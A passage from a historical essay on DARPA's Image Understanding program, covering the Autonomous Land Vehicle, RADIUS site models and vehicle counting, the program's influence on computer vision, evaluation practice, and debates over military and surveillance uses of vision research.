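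The vision system was very sensitive to road conditions. Shadows, fresh asphalt patches and dirt from heavy vehicles caused errors, as did low autumn sunlight glittering on pebbles in the surface. Maryland's first program sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second assumed flat ground, the third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Carnegie-Mellon had similar trouble in a Pittsburgh park, where its smaller vehicle misidentified tree trunks as roads and the researchers had to mark the edges of the path with masking tape.

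### The dispute over demonstrations

DARPA had intended the vehicle to test new research as well as to impress visitors. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie-Mellon, who inspected the project for DARPA in November 1987, praised Martin Marietta but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to assemble for a show. His colleague Chuck Thorpe had worried earlier that engineering and demonstrations would displace the scientific goals.

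The company's methods support their complaint. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time for other people's experiments. They also concentrated on speed, although some problems, such as how best to segment an image, were easier to study on a slow vehicle. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

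Kelly had deliberately set a demanding schedule because he expected a difficult application to advance research. He also invited the press, since visible progress would help keep the support of Congress and the armed services. Saul Amarel, who took over IPTO in 1985, agreed that applications gave scattered research projects a common aim. Some research reached the vehicle in 1986, when Carnegie-Mellon supplied programs for planning paths, detecting obstacles and calibrating sensors, and the company sent an employee to work with Thorpe.

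The demonstrations were one of several obstacles. DARPA hired Martin Marietta before it signed most of the research contracts, and MIT's began three months after the first demonstration, so little new research was available at the outset. Martin Marietta's computers also did not run Unix, the operating system that the universities used. In 1988 DARPA abandoned the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test facility, but few came, and many preferred to collect its images and take them home.

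Ohlander had supported a separate research vehicle at Carnegie-Mellon, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab, which had no public deadlines. DARPA also paid the university to combine the other laboratories' vision programs into one system. The team found these programs hard to combine and unreliable outside the laboratory, and decided to write its own. The demonstration schedule made it harder to test new ideas, but removing it would not have made the laboratories' programs work together.

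The first phase of the vehicle project cost more than $13 million, and keeping the vehicle available for research would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles and showed little interest. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, and the vehicle never entered service. Carnegie-Mellon continued with Navlab. In 1992 DARPA began another autonomous vehicle program, this time with the Army's full support.

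### RADIUS and site models

In the 1990s the program returned to photo interpretation with RADIUS, short for Research and Development for Image Understanding Systems. RADIUS was meant to help analysts compare a new photograph with a three-dimensional model of the same place, called a site model. Software that compares two photographs pixel by pixel will report changes in weather, sunlight and camera angle along with anything of military interest. With a site model and the camera's position, software can project the model's roads and parking areas onto the new photograph and search only there for vehicles. SRI's researchers had made the same argument in the 1970s about looking for box cars on railway lines.

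By the mid-1990s, DARPA was paying five institutions for research related to RADIUS, mainly on building site models and detecting change, according to *RADIUS-related research programs* (Strat and Hoogs, 1996). VisionBib's *General Site Model Use, Program Surveys* lists a 1997 book by Oscar Firschein and Thomas Strat, who both managed the Image Understanding program in the 1990s. The book collected reports on RADIUS, many of which had already appeared at the program's workshops. One chapter, *The Radius Common Development Environment* (Heller and Quam, 1997), described the shared software, which SRI had developed from an earlier mapmaking system.

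#### Building the models

Someone had to draw the site model before it could save any time. Quam, Fua and colleagues (1998), in *RADIUS*, described SRI's methods for speeding this up. The user roughly sketches a road or building, and the program moves the outline until it fits the image. For a smooth road drawn as a chain of points, it minimises

$$E = E_D + E_I, \qquad E_I = -\frac{1}{|C|}\int_C |\nabla I|\,ds.$$

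$E_I$ is the negative of the average change in brightness along the curve $C$, so it is lowest when the curve lies on a strong edge. $E_D$ increases when neighbouring points move apart or the curve bends sharply, which stops the outline from jumping to every bright mark beside the road. If several photographs show the same object, the program can add their image terms and adjust the outline in three dimensions.

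In a test on roads, this reduced the user's effort to about a fifth, measured in mouse clicks or time spent moving the mouse. The user still had to identify the road and place the first sketch. Quam and colleagues wrote that thirty years of research had produced many programs for particular tasks, but that reliable vision in more general circumstances had "proved elusive". They responded with a system that recorded the conditions each program needed and chose a suitable program for the analyst's task.

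#### Finding and counting vehicles

Maryland used site models to monitor vehicles. Chellappa, Burlina and colleagues (1998), in *Site Model Based Image Registration and Change Detection*, described two methods. The first looked for convoys and well-filled parking areas, where vehicles stand at fairly regular intervals. Regular spacing produces a repeating pattern of edges, which appears as a peak in the pattern's Fourier transform. If a vehicle is $l$ pixels long and the gaps range from $\epsilon l$ to $\mu l$, the peak should lie at a frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, where

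$$\frac{1}{(1+\mu)l} < f < \frac{1}{(1+\epsilon)l}.$$

For example, vehicles 10 pixels long with gaps of 5 to 30 pixels should give a peak between 0.025 and 0.067 cycles per pixel. The program searched only this range for the first peak, then looked for another at twice that frequency as confirmation.

The researchers tried this on 40 pictures of a model board, a miniature site with roads and parking areas. The program detected 97 percent of the active parking areas and wrongly reported activity in 11 percent of the inactive ones. It detected 83 percent of the active road segments and wrongly reported activity on 17 percent of the inactive ones. Because the test had 24 active road segments and 235 inactive ones, about 40 of the program's 60 road alerts were false.

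The second method counted individual vehicles. It treated a vehicle as a box and used the camera's position to calculate how large the box should appear. It then looked for matching outlines and checked for shadows. The totals below combine the results that Chellappa and colleagues reported for each real site.

| Site | Vehicles present | Vehicles found | False detections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight parking lots, Fort Hood | 893 | 759 (85%) | 62 |
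| Six parking lots, Denver | 662 | 538 (81%) | 76 |
| Long road at Fort Hood, two images | 48 | 31 (65%) | 0 |

The result for the long road was poor because its vehicles were less than 7 pixels long. Poor contrast, clutter, puddles, oil stains and vehicles parked at different angles also caused problems. For detecting change, the variation in accuracy between parking lots may matter more than the average. Including its false detections, the program counted 225 vehicles in a Fort Hood lot that held 218, but only 70 in another that held 91. An analyst comparing that 70 with an accurate earlier count of 91 might have wrongly concluded that 21 vehicles had left.

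#### Use by analysts

RADIUS came closer to its intended users than the land vehicle had. A project meeting agenda, *RADIUS Oct 5 94* (Hoogs, 1994), included plans to deliver a test system, evaluate it and support operations. Maryland first installed its vehicle counter in the system in September 1994. The following June, the researchers found that a misalignment between two sets of image coordinates had greatly reduced the counter's accuracy. They corrected the fault and expected to include the new version in the November 1995 delivery. These deliveries were for testing, and it is not clear whether analysts ever used the system in their daily work.

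### The program's managers and its last years

Robert Simpson, an Air Force officer, took over the vision program from Ohlander in 1985. In 1986 DARPA merged IPTO with the office responsible for the land vehicle to form the Information Science and Technology Office. Jack Schwartz became its director in 1987. He doubted that artificial intelligence had any general principles and told two companies working on expert systems to expect no further contracts. The Image Understanding program continued after the merger and Schwartz's review.

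*1994 Image Understanding Workshop* (1994), the schedule for the program's Monterey workshop, listed Firschein as manager and put attendance at about 220, roughly three times the 1977 figure. Strat had succeeded him by the time of the *1996 Image Understanding Workshop* (1996), when the program belonged to DARPA's Information Systems Office. The program held another workshop in November 1998. It is unclear whether DARPA closed the program after that meeting, or why.

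## The program's influence on computer vision and later judgments of it

### Laboratories and people

Some laboratories stayed with the program for about two decades. Six of the seven universities under contract in May 1978 (USC, Maryland, Carnegie-Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Rochester) gave progress reports at the Monterey workshop in November 1994. SRI also reported, and Honeywell and Hughes presented papers on finding targets. VisionBib's *Journals starting with iuw*, an index of the later workshops, lists all six universities under 1997. Newer participants in 1994 included Columbia, Johns Hopkins, the University of Massachusetts and the Hebrew University in Jerusalem.

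Several researchers also stayed with the program. Grimson, who wrote MIT's stereo software in the 1970s, presented MIT's report in 1994. Fischler reported for SRI, Kanade for Carnegie-Mellon and Binford for Stanford.

It is harder to tell how much each group needed the money. SRI clearly needed it in 1975, when it dropped one subject at DARPA's request and took up another. Maryland had other sponsors, at least by the 1990s. For example, the Office of Naval Research paid for the history of the field that Azriel Rosenfeld wrote there in 1998.

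DARPA's earlier Image Processing Program may have changed careers in a similar way. Small thought its main effect was on later research, because it turned scattered work into a recognised specialty that attracted new people and continued without a dedicated program.

### Publications

The workshops had grown by 1994. Attendance that year was 220 on Monday, but the schedule in *1994 Image Understanding Workshop* gives about 400 for Tuesday, when the sessions included RADIUS and target recognition. It gives 130 for Wednesday, when some participants went to classified sessions elsewhere.

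The proceedings grew as well. DARPA's *Proceedings* (1987) contain 94 articles and reports in two volumes, and DARPA (1989) runs to 1,151 pages. VisionBib's *Journals starting with darp* lists 16 entries for 1980, 38 for 1985 and 77 for 1987. The index is incomplete, since it has fewer entries for 1987 than the proceedings contain, but it shows a clear upward trend. Much of the increase came after Strategic Computing began paying for vision research, which the opening sentence of the 1989 proceedings calls "a sizable subset" of the whole program. More contracts meant more reports, so the page count is a poor measure of new ideas.

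The individual papers are better evidence of the program's influence. Besides papers on RANSAC and the Lucas–Kanade method, the workshops included "Determining Optical Flow" in 1981, which describes how to measure the movement of brightness patterns across an image. Contractors often published the same work elsewhere. For example, a 1977 workshop paper on matching images to maps also appeared at that year's international conference on artificial intelligence. The workshops let the funded groups and their military sponsors see results early, but those results would probably have reached other researchers anyway.

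The program was still producing basic methods in 1992, long after its five-year deadline. A paper from that year's workshop described factorisation, which recovers an object's shape and the camera's motion from a video. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, cite Carlo Tomasi and Kanade's work on this method as an efficient way to calculate shape once a computer has matched points between images.

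Suppose a program follows $P$ points through $F$ frames and measures each position from the average position of all the points in that frame. If the camera is far away, each horizontal or vertical coordinate is a weighted sum of the point's three coordinates in space. The weights depend only on the camera's direction. All the measurements therefore fit into one equation,

$$W = MS,$$

where $W$ is the table of measurements, with $2F$ rows and $P$ columns. $M$ holds three numbers describing the camera for each row, and $S$ holds three coordinates for each point. For 50 points in 100 frames, $W$ has 10,000 entries, but $M$ and $S$ together have only 600 + 150 = 750. Standard linear algebra finds the $M$ and $S$ that best reproduce the measurements. The program then uses the fact that a camera's horizontal and vertical axes are perpendicular to choose among the possible solutions.

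### Work without DARPA's money

Much of computer vision began in fields that had little to do with DARPA. *From Image Analysis to Computer Vision* (Rosenfeld, 1998) traces research up to the end of the 1970s. In the 1950s, researchers were trying to make computers read printed text, count blood cells and recognise buildings in aerial photographs. Physicists needed to find the tracks of rare particles in thousands of pictures. These groups all had to separate the interesting parts of an image, measure them and classify them, and they developed many of the basic methods in the process. By the 1950s, some twenty years before the program started, researchers had suggested finding edges from the rate of change in brightness.

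Rosenfeld's first ten bibliographies contained nearly 5,000 references. He listed DARPA's workshops as one of many milestones, along with two other annual conferences that he also dated to 1977. He was a long-standing DARPA contractor, so he had no obvious reason to play down the program's importance.

DARPA's laboratories are more prominent in his account of three-dimensional vision. A robot sees nearby objects from unpredictable angles, so methods designed for flat pages or microscope slides do not work. MIT produced the first doctoral theses on recognising simple solids, calculating shape from shading and analysing motion from matched points. But researchers elsewhere also did important work in this area. Max Clowes in Britain helped explain how line drawings represent solid objects, Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn in the Netherlands studied the image motion that a moving observer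 sees, and a laboratory in Edinburgh built its own robot.

Much of MIT's early vision research came before the Image Understanding program began in 1975, but DARPA was already funding artificial intelligence there. The agency as a whole therefore has a stronger claim to have shaped three-dimensional vision than the program does. Without DARPA's funding, research on text, medical images and satellite pictures would very likely have continued, since each had its own users. Three-dimensional vision might have developed more slowly, with fewer large laboratories in the United States.

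Self-driving vehicles offer a more direct comparison. Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Germany built cars that could drive 1,000 km on the autobahn, according to Yuille and Kersten. A vision program detected the edges of the road and of other cars, and a control program steered. Motorways are easier to drive on than open country, but the cars were a major advance made outside DARPA's vehicle project.

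Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, give the agency much more credit. They concede that the Autonomous Land Vehicle did not succeed, but say that DARPA's later Grand Challenges "led to the first self-driving cars". In 2004 no entrant in the desert race lasted 30 minutes, but a year later five finished a course of more than 130 miles. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won the 2005 race, writes in the same article that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. Dickmanns's work makes Thrun's claim hard to accept. Thrun's evidence does support the narrower claim that the challenges contributed to Google's self-driving project, because most of the early members of its team had taken part in them.

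Rosenfeld thought practical progress had come largely from faster computers, which made even crude methods useful. If he was right, no sponsor of vision research deserves most of the credit for that progress.

### The lack of shared tests

Small noted that the Image Processing Program judged its results by eye and that some of its test pictures may not have been good enough to reveal a technique's limits. He recommended research on measuring image quality. The problem partly continued in the Image Understanding program, which ran early stereo tests without measured distances for comparison.

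The program did run some comparisons. The VisionBib index lists 1982 studies of target detection in infrared images, a 1990 comparison of motion programs and a 1993 evaluation of stereo methods. The 1994 workshop opened with a half-hour session called "Benchmarks for Evaluating Progress in Vision", led by Fischler, Kanade and William Thompson of the University of Utah. By 1996 the papers included two on sets of test images with known answers, one of them for RADIUS.

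DARPA went further in speech recognition. From the late 1980s its contractors ran their programs on the same recordings, and the government's standards agency compared the results with correct transcripts. The usual score was the word error rate,

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of words the program got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Five wrong words, two omissions and one addition in a passage of 100 words give an error rate of 8 percent. A sponsor could see which system was best and whether it had improved since the previous test.

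Vision researchers, too, had good reason to want a common test, because when each laboratory chose its own pictures, a better result might only mean that the pictures were easier. A common test would also have helped DARPA answer Heilmeier's question about what the department was getting for its money.

The main objection to a common test is that an image has no single correct transcript. A mapmaker wants the outline of a road, while an intelligence analyst may want to know whether the trucks on it have moved. Rosenfeld called most vision problems "mathematically ill-defined", even apparently simple ones such as counting cells or recognising buildings. A common test could also have pushed every laboratory towards the one task the organisers knew how to score.

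Researchers can partly deal with this by defining a narrow task and deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. Yuille and Kersten describe the standard approach, which is to calculate a program's average loss over a set of test images:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(W_i, \alpha(I_i)\big).$$

Here $I_i$ is an image, $\alpha(I_i)$ is the program's answer, $W_i$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the penalty for the difference between the two answers. In an invented example, one program misses 20 tanks and raises 100 false alarms in 1,000 images, while another misses 5 and raises 200. The first program is better if every mistake counts equally, because its loss is 0.12 and the second's is 0.205. But if missing a tank is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first program's loss is 0.30 and the second's is 0.25, so the second is better.

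This method still has a weakness, because vision programs generally struggle with images that differ much from the ones they learned from, as Yuille and Kersten note. A high score on clear photographs of Fort Hood would not guarantee good results in winter or at another base. Even so, vision researchers now routinely use shared test sets, which suggests that DARPA could have adopted the speech model for narrow tasks such as stereo and vehicle detection. The speech model would have been much less suitable for Licklider's original goal of general image interpretation.

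### Military purpose and surveillance

Historians and computer scientists disagree about how much military funding shaped the field. James Dobson, who teaches English at Dartmouth College, argued in *The Birth of Computer Vision* (2023) that military research had a lasting influence on the field's methods. Nichols (2024) writes in *James E. Dobson, The Birth of Computer Vision* that the book traces the field to automatic photo interpretation and concentrates on American work from the 1950s to the 1970s.

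Dobson explained his method in Dartmouth's *Probing the Origins of Computer Vision* (2023). He started with popular techniques in OpenCV, a widely used library of vision software, and traced who had invented them and why. This approach is good for finding the military origins of current techniques, but it cannot show how much early vision research was military because it leaves out everything that did not survive into OpenCV.

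Rosenfeld's history is a useful corrective because he gives equal attention to text, medicine and physics. The two accounts can overlap, as they do for the Hough transform, a way of finding lines in images. Nichols includes it among methods "initially designed for military purposes", but Paul Hough invented it to find particle tracks in physics photographs. Researchers at SRI later adapted it while working on a robot for DARPA.

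Researchers had mixed feelings about the military's role in their work. Some were content to continue, but Dobson found that during the Vietnam War, Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the Perceptron, wanted to distance himself from the military system behind his earlier work.

#### Links to surveillance patents

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from one leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents in a random sample the team examined closely involved extracting data about people. It also reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents increased fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

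The team read 100 papers and 100 patents by hand and used a program to search the rest for words associated with surveillance, according to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which reported on an earlier version of the study. They needed the close reading partly because papers often call people "objects".

With a sample of 100 papers, chance could move the 90 percent figure by about six points either way. The category is also broad, as it includes software that helps a car avoid pedestrians. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, replied to this objection that such cars still record people without their consent and that police have requested the footage. The fivefold increase is harder to interpret because it is a rise in the number of papers, and some rise would have occurred as the conference grew even if the proportion linked to surveillance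 had stayed the same. A patent also does not prove that anyone built or used the invention.

Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, published the study's ranking of institutions. Microsoft came first, Carnegie-Mellon second and MIT third. Both universities had been in DARPA's program since the 1970s, but the ranking does not show whether DARPA's money led to the patents.

The program's own papers provide a closer link. Those from 1996 described a neural network for detecting faces, and those from 1997 described several video surveillance projects, a system for detecting people and another for classifying human behaviour. A 1998 paper described a monitoring system for the US Army in Bosnia. The workshops that produced these papers also covered brain scans, surgery and microscope images, so some of the research had clear civilian uses.

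#### Responses to the criticism

In a commentary published with the study, Jathan Sadowski agreed that it revealed "an intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance. Birhane suggested that vision researchers could refuse surveillance projects on grounds of conscience or study the field's ethics. *Abstracted Away* (2026), an account by graduate students, says the study and news of military uses made them worry that improving AI would require complicity. They found other students curious about the social effects of research but emotionally distant from them.

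Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, investigated the companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences from 2004 to 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, other web pages and existing databases, and found that 44 percent of the 469 sponsors had military or surveillance ties. About 30 percent of those with ties did not publicly disclose them. A large company counts as having a tie even if most of its business is civilian, so the 44 percent figure does not measure how much of the research serves military purposes.

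### What remains in use

RANSAC and Lucas–Kanade are still in OpenCV. Programmers use RANSAC to discard false matches when they join photographs into a panorama or work out a camera's position. Lucas–Kanade is useful for tracking points between successive video frames, where the shifts are usually small.

Learned neural networks have replaced much of the program's work on recognition. ACRONYM needed a person to describe an aircraft's shape and write rules for finding it. A network adjusts its weights using labelled examples and can work directly on the pixels. This approach drew on the neural networks of Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and later Yann LeCun, both working outside DARPA's program. The program's work on geometry has changed less. A network may find better matches between two photographs, but some will still be wrong, and RANSAC can remove them whatever method produced them.

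Networks have also brought automatic photo interpretation closer to military use. Garcia and Katirai argue that poor accuracy kept military AI marginal for decades. They describe Project Maven, a Pentagon program documented in 2017 that uses AI to detect objects in drone footage. Emails leaked in 2018 showed that Google had tried to hide its part in the project.

An image interpreter's job includes deciding whether a change matters as well as detecting objects. It is unclear how much American military imagery is now handled by software without an analyst checking the result.
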